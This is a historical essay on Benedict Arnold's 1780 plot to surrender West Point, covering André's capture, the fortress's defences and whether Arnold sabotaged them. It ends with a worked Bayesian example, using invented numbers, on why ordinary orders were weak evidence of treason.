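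DiSanto (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of John André's Captors in Popular Culture*, defends André's three captors against recent historians who class them with the Skinners. He identifies them as members of the Westchester militia who had a week off duty. New York did not pay off-duty men for such patrols but let them keep the contraband they seized, so taking André's property was legal. The three men sold his horse and watch and shared the money with their companions.

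DiSanto also argues that Williams asked about money as a trick, which led André to reveal that he was a British officer. This conflicts with Paulding's testimony that André had said so before the search. Williams may have been tempted, or may have wanted to hear how much the prisoner was worth. In a remark quoted by the Clements Library, André said that the men "rifled" him, which could describe either a robbery or a search.

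Washington called André's captors "men of great virtue" on 26 September, but he told Congress in the same letter that he did not yet know their names, so he can hardly have looked into their motives. They may well have gone out hoping for plunder. But they turned down a very large offer and gave André and his papers to the army, which Skinners would have had little reason to do.

### Colonel Jameson's decision

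Lieutenant Colonel John Jameson commanded the post at North Castle. Sparks writes that Jameson knew Arnold's handwriting well and could see that the papers were in it. But Jameson ordered Lieutenant Allen to take the prisoner to Arnold under guard. Allen carried a short letter in which Jameson told Arnold that John Anderson had been on his way to New York with a pass in Arnold's name and papers "of a very dangerous tendency". The letter added that Jameson had sent the papers to Washington. A rider was taking them along the road to Hartford.

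DVIDS's *British Major Apprehended as a Spy (23 SEP 1780)*, an article by a US Army historian, says Jameson acted "under orders from Arnold". Jameson may have known about Arnold's instructions to Tallmadge and thought he was obeying them. But those instructions concerned a man coming from New York, and Jameson's letter shows he knew the prisoner had been heading toward it.

Tallmadge came back from patrol that evening and was astonished. He told Jameson that he suspected Arnold and offered to take full responsibility for acting on the suspicion. Jameson refused to do anything that implied distrust of his general. When Tallmadge asked him at least to bring the prisoner back, Jameson reluctantly agreed but insisted that the letter to Arnold should go on. Sparks was in touch with Tallmadge while writing his book, so this account probably comes from Tallmadge, who had reason to remember his own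 part favourably.

Jameson's written order to Allen supports the outline. In it, Jameson told Allen to turn back with Anderson and then carry the letter on to West Point. The only reason he gave was that an enemy party might be in the area and could rescue the prisoner. Allen was to show Arnold the order so that Arnold would know why Anderson had not come. Jameson may have believed this reason, or he may have chosen it to avoid offending Arnold.

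He later explained his conduct by saying he had thought the affair might be a British trick to destroy American confidence in Arnold. He also said he had not known that the *Vulture* was up the river, and had assumed that Arnold could reach the enemy only by riding through the American outposts, where someone would stop him.

The first reason is plausible. Soon after Arnold fled, the Americans intercepted a paper that seemed to implicate another of their major generals. Washington sent a sergeant to New York, posing as a deserter, to investigate, and the suspicion proved groundless. Sparks thinks the British had probably planted the paper. Jameson might have feared that they had planted the Arnold papers too, though a forger would have had to imitate Arnold's handwriting on all six and find a man willing to risk hanging.

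The second reason could justify telling Arnold about the capture, since Jameson assumed that a guilty Arnold could not get away. It does not justify sending him the prisoner, because a guilty Arnold would then have had control of the chief witness. Washington blamed the decision on "egregious folly, or bewildered conception". The mixture of precautions suggests bewilderment, since Jameson told Washington and Arnold at the same time, as if he could not decide which of them he was reporting to.

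### The morning of 25 September

Allen did not reach Arnold until Monday morning. Mark writes that a rainstorm delayed both him and the rider taking the papers to Washington. The second rider also missed Washington, who had gone to Hartford by the lower road and came back by the upper one without announcing the change. When the rider found out, he turned round and took the shortest way to West Point. This took him through Lower Salem, where Tallmadge had taken André, and he collected a letter there in which André told Washington who he was.

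Washington had meant to reach Arnold's headquarters on Sunday evening, but near Fishkill he met the French minister, Luzerne, who persuaded him to stay the night and talk. On Monday he would have arrived nearly in time for breakfast, but he turned off to look at the redoubts on the east bank. Most historians say that Hamilton went ahead to tell the Arnolds that Washington was coming. Newton, in *Was Alexander Hamilton sent ahead to notify Benedict Arnold of Washington’s arrival*, shows from letters written on 25 and 26 September that the messengers were James McHenry, an aide to Lafayette, and Samuel Shaw, an aide to General Henry Knox.

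Arnold was at breakfast with the two aides when Allen's letter arrived. He read it in front of them, said he had to go over to West Point, and went upstairs to tell his wife he was leaving. Then he rode to the landing and ordered his bargemen down the river. He told them he had to visit the *Vulture* under a flag of truce and be back in time to meet Washington, and promised them two gallons of rum if they hurried. Off Verplanck's Point he held up a white handkerchief. Livingston took the barge for a flag boat and let it pass. Once aboard the *Vulture*, Arnold told the bargemen they were prisoners. Clinton was disgusted and released them in New York.

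Sparks puts Arnold's departure at about ten o'clock, some two hours before Washington arrived. Washington had a quick breakfast and crossed to West Point, looking forward to a gun salute, but none was fired. An embarrassed officer who had not seen Arnold for two days hurried down the hill to meet Washington. Washington was surprised but spent an hour or two walking round the forts.

The rider with the papers reached Arnold's house while Washington was away, and Hamilton, who had stayed there, opened the packet. Washington learned of the treason at nearly four o'clock and sent Hamilton galloping to Verplanck's Point, but Arnold already had a six-hour start.

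Clinton probably heard nothing until the *Vulture* reached New York the next morning, so he could not take advantage of those hours. Washington could not be sure of that, nor did he know who else was in the plot. "Whom can we trust now?" he asked Lafayette and Knox. He sent for Livingston, who had let both Smith's boat and Arnold's barge go by and expected a hard questioning. Washington asked him nothing about the past, warned him to be vigilant, and said he was glad to have such an officer at the post. At midnight Greene, at Tappan, received Washington's order to march the army's left wing towards King's Ferry.

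### André's trial and death

On 29 September a board of fourteen generals under Greene examined André at Tappan. He admitted that he had not come ashore under a flag of truce, although claiming one would have been his best defence. The board found that he had landed secretly, changed his clothes within the American lines and carried intelligence under a false name. It advised that he be put to death as a spy. An American captain hinted to the British that Washington would exchange André for Arnold, but Clinton would not give up a man who had come over to his side. André asked for a firing squad. Washington did not answer, and André was hanged on 2 October.

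### Luck, error and safeguards

| Link | What it was | If it had gone otherwise | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| British gunboats chase Arnold away on 11 September | British error | He and André probably meet near the British lines, and André goes home by water | Fairly sure they would have met, less sure they would have finished |
| Colquhoun will not row on the 20th | A safeguard: he feared the guard boats | André may be back aboard before Livingston opens fire | Unsure |
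| Livingston fires on the *Vulture* | An alert officer acting alone | Smith may agree to row André back | Unsure |
| Smith refuses to take the boat out | Luck | André very probably reaches New York | Fairly sure |
| Boyd's patrol stops the riders | A safeguard that partly worked | André rides on through the night and misses the three men | Fairly sure |
| André takes the Tarrytown road | Luck | He meets someone else, or nobody | Unsure |
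| André calls himself a British officer | British error | Paulding accepts the pass | Nearly sure |
| The men search him and find papers | A safeguard, helped by British error | No proof of a plot | Fairly sure |
| The men refuse his bribe | Loyalty, or hope of reward | André escapes, and the attack can go ahead | Fairly sure |
| Jameson sends the papers to Washington | A safeguard | Arnold can suppress the evidence | Fairly sure |
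| Tallmadge gets the prisoner back | One officer's judgement | André and Arnold may escape together | Fairly sure |
| Jameson lets the letter go on to Arnold | American error | Washington arrests Arnold | Fairly sure |
| Washington changes his route | Luck, in Arnold's favour | He may read the papers a day earlier | Unsure |

Smith's refusal to take André back to the *Vulture* was more important than Livingston's gun, and nobody has established why he refused. The ship was back in place by the time André wanted to leave, so the gun mattered only if it scared Smith. Mark suggests that the gun may have altered the course of the war, which gives it too much credit.

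Boyd deserves more credit for André's capture than he usually gets. He could hardly arrest two men with a genuine pass from the general commanding the district, but his questions and warnings delayed André by a night. Paulding and his friends took up their position at about eight the next morning. If André had ridden on in the dark, as he wanted to, he would probably have passed the spot before they arrived, though another party might have stopped him.

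Arnold's pass got André through the official checks because Arnold was entitled to issue it. It failed at Tarrytown only after André had contradicted it. Carrying the papers was a separate mistake. Jameson was ready to send André to Arnold even after seeing them, so he would almost certainly have done so if André had carried only a real pass and claimed to be on Arnold's business. Changing out of uniform helped get André hanged, but he would have had little chance of getting past Boyd in a red coat.

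Jameson sent the papers to Washington, so the plot was bound to come out soon, whatever happened to the prisoner. But he also wrote to Arnold, and that letter allowed Arnold to escape. Without it, Arnold would probably have been at his own table when Washington came for him, because Smith had told him on Saturday that all was well and he had no particular reason to run.

If André had reached New York, the British would probably have attacked within days, since their troops were already aboard ship. On the way down the river to his trial, he showed Tallmadge the place on the west shore where he would have landed with a picked force and climbed to the rear of Fort Putnam. Recalling this more than fifty years later, Tallmadge had the impression that hardly anything could have stopped André. But Washington was due back at West Point that weekend. If he had arrived before the British, he could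 have cancelled any order Arnold gave to send the garrison into the hills.

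## How weak West Point was, and how much was Arnold's doing

The British never attacked West Point, so nobody knows how long it would have held out in September 1780. The best evidence of its condition is the papers Arnold gave André, because Arnold and his officers drew up most of them in the weeks before the expected attack. Historians later also used Arnold's letters to the British and a survey of the ruins. This evidence suggests Arnold inherited most of the faults in the walls but probably made the shortage of men worse.

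### The captured papers

Five of the six papers in André's stockings described the fortress. Major Bauman's artillery orders and a return of the guns were both dated 5 September. The engineer Villefranche had signed a list of how many men the works needed. Arnold had written a two-page description of the forts and redoubts, and an estimate of his forces on 13 September. The sixth was a copy of a statement on the army's situation that Washington had put to a council of war on 6 September.

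Washington told Congress that the papers were all in Arnold's handwriting, but Villefranche signed the one that the New York State Archives catalogues as *A list of the number of men necessary for West Point*, and Bauman signed the artillery orders. Who wrote each paper affects how far to trust it. Bauman and Villefranche were doing their jobs and had no reason to mislead Sir Henry Clinton. Arnold wrote the description and the estimate for Clinton as a buyer, and wanted him to think the fortress was weak enough to capture, with a garrison large enough to be worth paying for.

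The papers ended up among those of Governor George Clinton, which the state legislature bought in 1853, according to New York State Archives' *Papers found on British spy Major Andre ("Andre Papers")*. The series now has twelve leaves, including Arnold's passes, a memorandum of addresses that André was carrying, and a note Smith wrote to his brother after the capture.

### Too few men for the walls

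Arnold's estimate covered the whole command, from the forts to the cavalry near the British lines. The figures below come from the New York State Archives Partnership Trust's *Estimate of Forces at West Point, 1780*. The transcription gives 458 Connecticut militia, corrected here to 488 because Arnold's subtotal adds up only if he wrote that number.

| Troops | Number | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
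| Massachusetts and New Hampshire militia | 992 | West Point, apart from 166 boatmen at Verplanck's and Stony Points |
| Militia "on command" or on extra services | 852 | Fishkill, New Windsor and elsewhere |
| Connecticut militia | 488 | Near North Castle |
| New York levies, raised for short service | 115 | Towards the British lines |
| Colonel Lamb's artillery regiment | 167 | Not stated, but presumably West Point |
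| Colonel Livingston's regiment | 80 | Verplanck's and Stony Points |
| Colonel Sheldon's dragoons | 142 | Towards the British lines, about half of them with horses |
| Boatmen and craftsmen | 250 | Not stated |
| **Total** | **3,086** | |

Arnold noted that the 852 men "on command," the army's phrase for soldiers away on separate duty, could be called in. Until they were, he had at most 826 militiamen to hold the forts on both sides of the river, along with Lamb's gunners and any help from the craftsmen.

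Arnold's total just covered the 3,000 men Clinton was paying for. He reached 3,000 only by counting both the men on command and the troops near the British lines, whom he could not easily have handed over at West Point. He may also have rounded some figures up, so the real garrison could have been smaller than he claimed.

Engineers' rules for sizing a garrison help show whether 826 men were enough. Military manuals of the time allowed two feet of wall for each pair of soldiers, one standing behind the other. A redoubt therefore needed about one man per foot of wall, not counting the space its cannon took up. Cubbison (2004), in *The Redoubts of West Point*, applied this rule to six of the works on the land side: Redoubts 1 to 4, and Fort Webb and Fort Wyllys on the ridge south of Fort Putnam. His figures add up to 1,338 men.

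If Arnold had put all 826 militiamen into those six works, he would have filled about three-fifths of the places. Nobody would have been left for Fort Putnam, Constitution Island, the redoubts on the east bank or Fort Arnold, which alone needed more than 620 infantry. If he had called in all 852 absent men, he would have had 1,678, enough to fill the six works with 340 to spare, but not enough to man Fort Arnold as well.

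These figures are textbook full complements, and a smaller party could have held a redoubt for a time. They are also approximate, since Cubbison gives Redoubt 3 a garrison of 150 here and 130 in the report he wrote a year later. But the shortage of men is too large for these differences to account for it. Washington had never given West Point enough soldiers to line every wall, and on 13 September about half the militia meant for the forts was somewhere else. Arnold could be responsible only for some of the absences, because any commander would have had men working at Fishkill.

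### Guns, gunners and broken walls

The guns were also thinly spread. The next table sets Cubbison's figures for men and guns beside the faults Arnold described to the British, taken from the text in Bolton's *The History of the Several Towns, Manors, and Patents of the County*. The gunners listed are those Bauman ordered to each work in an alarm, as printed in Bolton's *A History of the County of Westchester*. Each gun is named for the weight of its shot in pounds.

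| Work | Infantry needed | Guns | Gunners ordered there | Faults Arnold named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Webb | 375 | One 12-pounder, two 6-pounders, one 4-pounder | 4 | Wood and bundled sticks, dry and easily set on fire; easy approaches; slight abatis |
| Fort Wyllys | 250 | Two 18-pounders, three 3-pounders | 13 | No bomb-proofs; its batteries lay outside the fort |
| Redoubt 1 | 180 | One 12-pounder, four 9-pounders, all outside the redoubt | 22, shared with Redoubt 2 | Walls only 4 feet thick on three sides; no ditch; slight, single abatis |
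| Redoubt 2 | 160 | Two 9-pounders | Shared with Redoubt 1 | The same as Redoubt 1 |
| Redoubt 3 | 150 | None | None | A wooden wall 3 feet thick, dry and easily set on fire; single abatis |
| Redoubt 4 | 223 | Two 6-pounders | 4 | Slight abatis; higher ground 500 yards to the west |

Fort Webb was to have a non-commissioned officer and three men for four guns. Infantrymen could have helped to haul and load, but they would have come from the same small pool of men. Bauman had little choice, since Lamb's 167 gunners had to serve more than a dozen works. The shortage of artillerymen does not look like Arnold's doing.

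In his most alarming note, Arnold described Fort Putnam, on the height above Fort Arnold, as "wanting great repairs". The east wall had broken down and was being rebuilt from the foundation, which left that side open. On the west side, the chevaux-de-frise (timbers set with sharpened stakes) had many breaks. The fort did have two bomb-proofs and a store for provisions.

The open side faced Fort Arnold and the river. André later told Tallmadge that he had planned to climb from the shore to the "rear" of Fort Putnam, by which he may have meant this side. If so, Arnold had told the British which side to attack.

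Arnold did not necessarily make the gap, however. A wall that had already fallen would have needed rebuilding under any commander, and "rebuilding" suggests that men were working on it. Arnold could have ordered them to pull down a wall that might have stood for another year, or assigned too few men to the work so that the gap stayed open. To show either, a historian would need to know when the work started and how many men did it.

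### Washington, Gouvion and Greene

Washington had to prepare for an attack before anyone could inspect West Point carefully. On 25 September he wrote to a Colonel Wade that "General Arnold is gone to the Enemy", and on the 26th he wrote to him about provisions and water for the men at West Point, according to SNAC's *George Washington Letters, 1780*. On the 27th Washington ordered the commanding officer there to distribute the troops to their posts with ten days' provisions, gather intelligence and report any enemy movement. He warned the officer that the British would have learned about the defences from Arnold, and said that a militia force would also deploy.

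The order for ten days' provisions may suggest that Arnold had let the food reserves run down, since Washington had told him in August that each fort and redoubt was to have its own. But food had been short all summer, and Washington was also bringing in four brigades that needed feeding, so the order would have been sensible even if the storerooms had been full.

Washington left Colonel Jean-Baptiste Gouvion, a French engineer, to help with the arrangements. Gouvion was well placed to survey the damage because he was there within days of Arnold's flight, before new troops could alter the works, and, unlike Arnold, he was not trying to sell the fortress. Arnold's two-page description cannot establish who caused the faults, but a survey by Gouvion might, if he asked the garrison when each wall had fallen and who had ordered the repairs.

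Greene took over in early October and soon asked for help. On 9 October he told Governor Clinton that every effort was needed to "compleat" the works, and that Washington had told him to leave nothing untried. He gave two reasons, the condition of the works and what the enemy had learned about them through Arnold's treason. In that sentence of *Nathanael Greene to George Clinton*, he blamed Arnold for the enemy's knowledge but did not say who was to blame for the condition of the works.

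The verb he chose fits unfinished fortifications better than wrecked ones. He was also writing to the governor, whom Arnold had asked for help with repairs on 22 August. Arnold and a loyal general therefore told the governor much the same thing about West Point less than seven weeks apart, so Arnold's letter is poor evidence of sabotage.

The garrison's orders for October, which Cubbison quotes from an orderly book, show how much routine the new commanders had to restore. On 7 October officers in the outer redoubts were ordered to close the gates at retreat, the evening drum call, and keep them closed until full daylight. On the 11th the guards at Fort Wyllys and Redoubts 1 to 4 were told to stay inside the works night and day. Engineers were to build small powder magazines of planks in the four redoubts and finish some temporary guardhouses that General St. Clair had ordered. Another order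 about the gates followed on the 19th.

Discipline had probably been loose, because commanders do not usually repeat an order that everyone is obeying. Arnold may have encouraged this or only tolerated it. Militiamen on short service were often hard to discipline, and the trouble evidently continued after he left.

The order of 7 October also reported that troops were burning the abatis. They were using part of the defences as firewood almost two weeks after Arnold fled, so he had not ordered it. Soldiers may have done the same under his command, which would help to explain why he found the abatis so slight. The burning also means that the garrison was short of wood, so Arnold's woodcutting parties served a real need even if he made them too large.

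### Sparks and the first histories

Jared Sparks had far better evidence for the meeting with André than for the state of the fortress. In his preface, he names the records of Smith's trial as his main source on André's part in the story. The court wanted to know whether Smith had helped Arnold, so its witnesses talked about boats, passes, horses and roads. They had little reason to discuss how many men were cutting wood in August. This probably explains why Sparks can follow André almost hour by hour but is vague about what Arnold did to the garrison beforehand.

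Sparks was also ready to believe the worst of Arnold. He opens the biography with stories of a boy who mangled young birds and scattered broken glass where schoolchildren would cut their feet. He writes that people had preserved these anecdotes, but he does not say who. By 1835 everyone knew how Arnold's career had ended, and that knowledge may have shaped what neighbours remembered of his childhood. The same hindsight could make an ordinary work party look like part of the plot.

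Sparks trusted Sir Henry Clinton's official account too readily and accepted that Arnold's wife had known nothing about the plot. He was a careful researcher, but the people who could have corrected these mistakes kept their letters private.

In 1848, five years before the state bought Governor Clinton's papers, Bolton printed the captured artillery orders and part of the captured estimate of forces. Readers could then check how many men had been away from the forts, although the documents covered only a few days in September and gave no earlier figures for comparison.

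### What changed in 1941

Carl Van Doren's publication of the letters from Sir Henry Clinton's papers changed accounts of the plot much more than accounts of the fortress. The letters showed that the treason began in May 1779, more than seven months before Arnold's court-martial opened, so the verdict and reprimand could not have driven him to the British. Sparks's readers could easily conclude that they had, because he described the trial in one chapter and Arnold's first thoughts of betrayal in the next.

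The most useful document on West Point itself was the description Arnold wrote in June 1780, while Howe was in command. Before 1941, historians could compare Arnold's September description only with what loyal officers had written. After that, they could also compare it with his June description, which he also wrote for the British.

Comparing Arnold's remarks from June and September is more useful because he had the same reason to exaggerate both times. In June he complained of neglect and bad workmanship. In September he was still listing thin walls, missing bomb-proofs and poor obstacles. Nothing in his remarks on Fort Putnam, Forts Webb and Wyllys or Redoubts 1 to 4 suggests that he had made them worse, although he was waiting for £20,000 and had every reason to boast of doing so.

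Arnold might have left this out because he meant to tell André in person. They talked for hours, and nobody else heard most of the conversation. Still, if he had spent seven weeks ruining the fortifications, the description was an obvious place to point out the results.

The letters reveal least about the most important weeks, because Arnold disguised them as letters about trade and could include little about work parties or walls. Van Doren's discovery leaves no doubt that Arnold intended to surrender West Point, but it does not show what he did to it in August.

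### What Peggy Arnold knew

People began to believe Peggy Arnold was innocent on the day her husband fled. *Her Horror at the Guilt of the Traitor* quotes a letter from Alexander Hamilton to his fiancée, in which he wrote that there was "every reason to believe she was intirely unacquainted with the plan". He had watched her rave, weep and clutch her baby. She had accused Washington of plotting to murder the child.

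Hamilton's reasons were her grief and her claim that she first learned of the plot when Arnold came upstairs to say goodbye. Neither proves much. She could have known about the treason for a year and still been terrified when it failed, because her husband had just left her and their baby among his enemies. Hamilton was also too moved to be a good judge. He wrote that her suffering made him wish he were her brother, so that he had a right to defend her.

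The authorities in Philadelphia were less sympathetic. They found a letter from André to her, ostensibly about millinery, and banished her from the city that autumn. The letter was suspicious because it proved that she had been in touch with a British officer, but it did not prove that she knew about West Point.

Another story came from Aaron Burr, who later married Peggy Arnold's friend Theodosia Prevost. According to Burr's biographer James Parton, Peggy stopped at Paramus, New Jersey, on her way home and told Prevost that she was tired of the theatricals. She supposedly added that she had persuaded her husband to surrender West Point. The story appeared in print only after Burr and both women were dead. The Shippen family replied that Burr had invented it because Peggy had once refused his advances.

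Burr's third-hand story about Arnold's wife would be weak evidence without the letters Van Doren printed, which show that André expected her help as early as May 1779. The king later gave her £350 for "her services, which were meritorious", which is hard to explain if she had done nothing for the British. She very probably knew that her husband was dealing with them, and may well have helped with the letters. The claim that she talked him into treason rests almost entirely on Burr's story, and Arnold had enough grievances and debts to think of it himself.

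Peggy Arnold's knowledge of the plot has little bearing on the state of the fortress. She reached headquarters only in September, and no known evidence connects her with any order about walls or work parties.

### How old the faults were

Cubbison surveyed the remains of the redoubts for the US Military Academy. His findings are especially useful here because he was not trying to settle how guilty Arnold was. The Americans had built several serious design faults into the redoubts before Arnold arrived.

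Redoubt 4 is the clearest case of a weakness that Arnold did not cause. Work on the four numbered redoubts began in July 1779, when he was in Philadelphia. The builders faced Redoubt 4 west, where they expected an attack, and left it with no good way to fire on attackers from the north. They put the powder magazine in a corner exposed to the enemy. The openings for its two guns pointed back into the American position, so attackers who captured the redoubt could have turned the guns on the rest of the fortress. Historians at the academy have suggested that the Americans hurried the work and changed the plan after the British advanced to Stony Point at the end of May 1779.

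Fort Arnold also had an odd projection, about 30 feet by 80, which stuck out from its east wall and would have been easy to hit from the side. Cubbison found nothing like it in the engineering manuals. He thinks General Samuel Parsons, a lawyer, added it in 1778 when he cut down a French engineer's enormous plan without professional help.

The remains also support parts of Arnold's description. At Redoubt 1, Arnold reported no ditch and no guns inside the walls, and Cubbison found no trace of either. At Redoubt 4, the two 6-pounders he reported match the two openings. But he did not mention the ditch, generally about twelve feet wide, that protected the redoubt on the west and north. The Americans may have dug it after he left. He also reported no bomb-proofs at Fort Wyllys, where the ruins include a structure that one archaeologist took for a bomb-proof and Cubbison takes for a guardhouse.

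Arnold was therefore fairly accurate about the weaknesses but may have left out some of the strengths. Cubbison admires several of the works that Arnold criticized. He calls Fort Wyllys well designed and strongly built, and he thinks Redoubts 1 and 2 must have been very sturdy to survive so well. But the surviving material is mostly stone and packed earth. The dry timber that Arnold expected to burn is gone, so Cubbison cannot show that Arnold was wrong about it.

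### Sabotage or neglect

The Clements Library says Arnold deliberately scattered his troops to weaken West Point's defences. Mark agrees and adds that Arnold also weakened the fortifications themselves. The opposing view is that Arnold took over a neglected post with too few men and needed only to leave it as it was. The evidence favours the view that he dispersed the soldiers deliberately, but that the walls and guns were already in poor condition and he left them that way.

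The figure of 852 absent men is the strongest support for the charge that Arnold scattered his men. According to the catalogue entry for SNAC's *Letters*, a soldier at West Point wrote to his friend Lieutenant David Kalley about Arnold's inspection of the forts and his orders sending men to New Windsor to gather wood. New Windsor is one of the two places Arnold named when he listed the absent men, so he had probably sent at least some of them there.

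Arnold's failure to call the woodcutters back is more suspicious than his original order. By 13 September he had accepted Clinton's terms and was arranging to meet André. If Sellers is right, he had also told his officers that Washington expected an attack. An honest commander who believed that warning would have wanted the woodcutters close to the redoubts. Arnold knew how many were away, because he wrote the number down for the British. Six days later Clinton readied his men and ships.

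An innocent explanation remains possible. Autumn was coming, the garrison needed fuel, and soldiers without it were apt to burn the abatis. But having men at New Windsor and Fishkill also suited the plot, since they still counted towards the 3,000.

If Arnold was responsible for all 852 absences, he removed at most about half the militia who might have defended the forts. His true share must be smaller, because Howe or Greene would also have sent some men to the depots and the woods. Even with all 852 men back, West Point would have had too few infantry to fill its works, because Washington had decided to keep the garrison small.

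The charge that Arnold let the fortifications deteriorate is much weaker. The design of the redoubts and the shortage of bomb-proofs dated from before August, and rocky ground prevented ditches at several of the redoubts. He may have slowed the repairs at Fort Putnam or elsewhere. Lamb's complaint about the work details fits this, since men sent to cut wood could not rebuild walls. But slow building was normal at a post short of food, tools and labour, and Arnold's requests for help look much like Greene's.

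There is also no good reason to accuse Arnold of stripping the forts of guns. The battery beside Redoubt 2 had openings for six cannon but held only two 9-pounders in September 1780. Cubbison thinks the batteries there and at Redoubt 1 had too few guns, "at least in 1780". The other four openings may have been empty since the battery was built. Only a return from 1779, or from Howe's months in command, could show whether guns had disappeared, and a historian would then have to find out who moved them.

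We can say with confidence that Arnold gave the British an accurate guide to the fortress, sent men to New Windsor for wood, and left a large part of the garrison dispersed when he knew an attack was near. He probably also kept more men away than the work required, though this is not proven. Claims that he damaged the walls, removed the guns or caused the basic shortage of troops are either unproven or wrong.

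A return of the garrison for June or July 1780, showing how many men Howe had on command, would do most to settle the question. If Howe usually had about half his militia at Fishkill, New Windsor and similar places, Arnold did little more than continue the practice when it suited his plan. If Howe had only a tenth of them away, and the army's needs had not changed much by September, it would be hard to believe that Arnold sent so many men away only to collect firewood.

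## What a discovery by accident shows about detection

An order Arnold gave in August 1780 was suspicious only if a traitor was more likely to give it than a loyal commander in the same post. For most of his orders, the difference was small.

### Why ordinary orders were weak evidence

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if one explanation is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. Suppose every traitor at West Point would have ordered men to cut wood, and nine out of ten loyal commanders would have done so too. The ratio is then about 1.1, so the order is very weak evidence of treason.

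*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares evidence that fits several explanations to a fever, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but gives little help in identifying the illness. He advises analysts to take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each possible explanation. Most people instead start with the explanation they favour, collect evidence that fits it, and fail to notice that much of it fits the alternatives too.

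The likelihood that a commander is guilty also depends on how often commanders sell their posts. Many American officers had debts or a quarrel with Congress, but hardly any are known to have offered the British a fortress.

### A worked example with invented numbers

If one commander in 1,000 is selling his post, the odds that a particular commander is a traitor are 1 to 999. Using Bayes' theorem, an observer updates those odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, provided the pieces are independent.

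The observer learns of five independent orders, each twice as likely to come from a traitor as from a loyal man. Doubling the odds five times raises them from 1 to 999 to 32 to 999, or about 3 percent. The commander is now about thirty times as likely to be a traitor as before, but he is still almost certainly loyal. If Washington had arrested every general against whom he had evidence like this, he would have arrested about 31 loyal men for each traitor.

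Then a patrol finds a document that is 1,000 times more likely to turn up if the commander is a traitor. The odds rise to 32,000 to 999, or about 97 percent. Without the five orders, the same document would have raised the chance only to about 50 percent. Weak evidence can therefore matter a lot once stronger evidence is found, so there is reason to record unusual orders even when none of them would justify an accusation.

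Arnold described the redoubts in two pages in his own hand, according to Consider the Source NY's *West Point's Redoubts, British Major John Andre, Benedict Arnold, c. 1780*. The description would have been harmless in a report to Washington, but it was damning because André had it in his stocking. The main innocent explanation left was a British forgery, which Jameson said he had considered. If the British would have framed one loyal general in 1,000 this way, the discovery was at most 1,000 times as likely if Arnold was a traitor as if he was loyal, however bad the papers looked.

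Arnold's letter asking for a meeting was at least as incriminating. The American Revolution Institute's *Benedict Arnold to John André (decoded), July 12, 1780* (2023) prints part of it, in which he also compared the American war effort to "the pangs of a dying man". Washington never saw the letter. Sir Henry Clinton did, but it could not prove that Arnold was sincere, because a loyal general setting a trap might have written the same words. A meeting would require Arnold to do things that were hard to explain unless he meant to surrender the fortress.

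### When five orders count for less than five

The example assumed that the five orders were independent, but a shortage of men could lead a loyal commander to leave redoubts thinly manned, put off repairs, take gunners away from their guns, combine guard posts and ask the governor for help. Because one shortage could explain all five orders, together they are much weaker evidence of treason than five independent warnings would be.

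More invented numbers can illustrate the size of the error. Suppose a traitor gives each order 80 percent of the time, whether or not he is short of men. A loyal commander gives each one 70 percent of the time when he is short of men and 20 percent when he is not, and he is short of men four times in ten. Overall, he gives each order 40 percent of the time, so any single order is still twice as likely from a traitor. But the chance that a loyal commander gives all five orders is now nearly 7 percent, compared with 1 percent if the orders were independent. The likelihood ratio for all five together therefore falls from 32 to about 5.

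The orders are even weaker evidence of treason to an observer who already knows about the shortage, as everyone at West Point did in 1780. The probability of each order is then 80 percent if the commander is a traitor and 70 percent if he is loyal, so all five together have a likelihood ratio of about 2, the same as a single order in the first calculation.

| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the commander is a traitor |
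|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Five independent orders | 32 | 3% |
| Five orders that a shortage might explain | about 5 | 0.5% |
| The same five, when the observer knows of the shortage | about 2 | 0.2% |
| The document alone | 1,000 | 50% |
| The document and five independent orders | 32,000 | 97% |
| The document and five orders, when the observer knows of the shortage | about 1,950 | 66% |

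Arnold's requests for the names of Lafayette's spies and for free passage for Smith's boat are stronger evidence against him than another work party would be, because a shortage of men could explain the work party but not the requests. An investigator should look for oddities that each need a separate innocent explanation.

A traitor can also choose acts that have a good excuse, which brings their likelihood ratio closer to 1. Heuer warns that a well-planned deception should leave little readily available evidence, so analysts should not dismiss the possibility merely because they see no sign of it. Taken alone, that advice could justify suspecting anybody. But the base rate of treason is low, so a commander with nothing unusual known about him is still very unlikely to be a traitor.

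Hospitals face a similar problem when many patients die under one nurse's care. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, point out that investigators in an ordinary murder case usually know there was a murder, whereas in these cases they must also ask whether there was any crime at all. Gill, Fenton and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*, discuss the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, who came under suspicion of murder in 2001, received a life sentence, and was declared innocent only in 2010. An inspector at West Point in August 1780 would likewise have had to ask both whether there was a plot and which orders served it. After 25 September everyone knew there had been a plot, and only the second question remained.

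### The plots that nobody finds

Arnold dealt with the British intermittently for sixteen months before the Americans found out. They did so because a chain of accidents led to André's capture, not because of anything Arnold did to the garrison. The capture is therefore better evidence of how dangerous it was to cross the lines overland than of the army's ability to recognise a disloyal general.

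We can also infer very little from it about how many other plots the army missed. One army might have two traitors, each with an even chance of discovery. A second might have ten, each with one chance in ten, and a third a hundred, each with one chance in a hundred. The probability of catching exactly one traitor is 50 percent in the first army, 39 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. A historian who knows only that an army caught one traitor can hardly tell the three apart, although they missed one, nine and ninety-nine.

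Historians face a selection problem because they can study only the plots that failed or came into the open. The staged defeat André proposed in 1779 might have succeeded and stayed secret, and nobody would then have searched Arnold's old orders for a pattern.

The British records also include André's letter of 10 May 1779, which mentions another conspirator the British could use if the arrangement with Arnold failed. The letter does not name him, but the Clements Library identifies him as Samuel Wallis, an associate of the British general William Howe, and says he later replaced Stansbury as Arnold's agent. The six papers in André's stockings were about the fortress and the army, so they would not have led anyone to Wallis.

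Historians can use the papers of Sir Henry Clinton, the British general who negotiated to buy West Point from Arnold, to identify some people whom the Americans never caught. If another general had offered Clinton a fortress, his letters would have had a fair chance of surviving with Arnold's. But the papers would not reveal a bargain made only in conversation, or one made with a different British officer.

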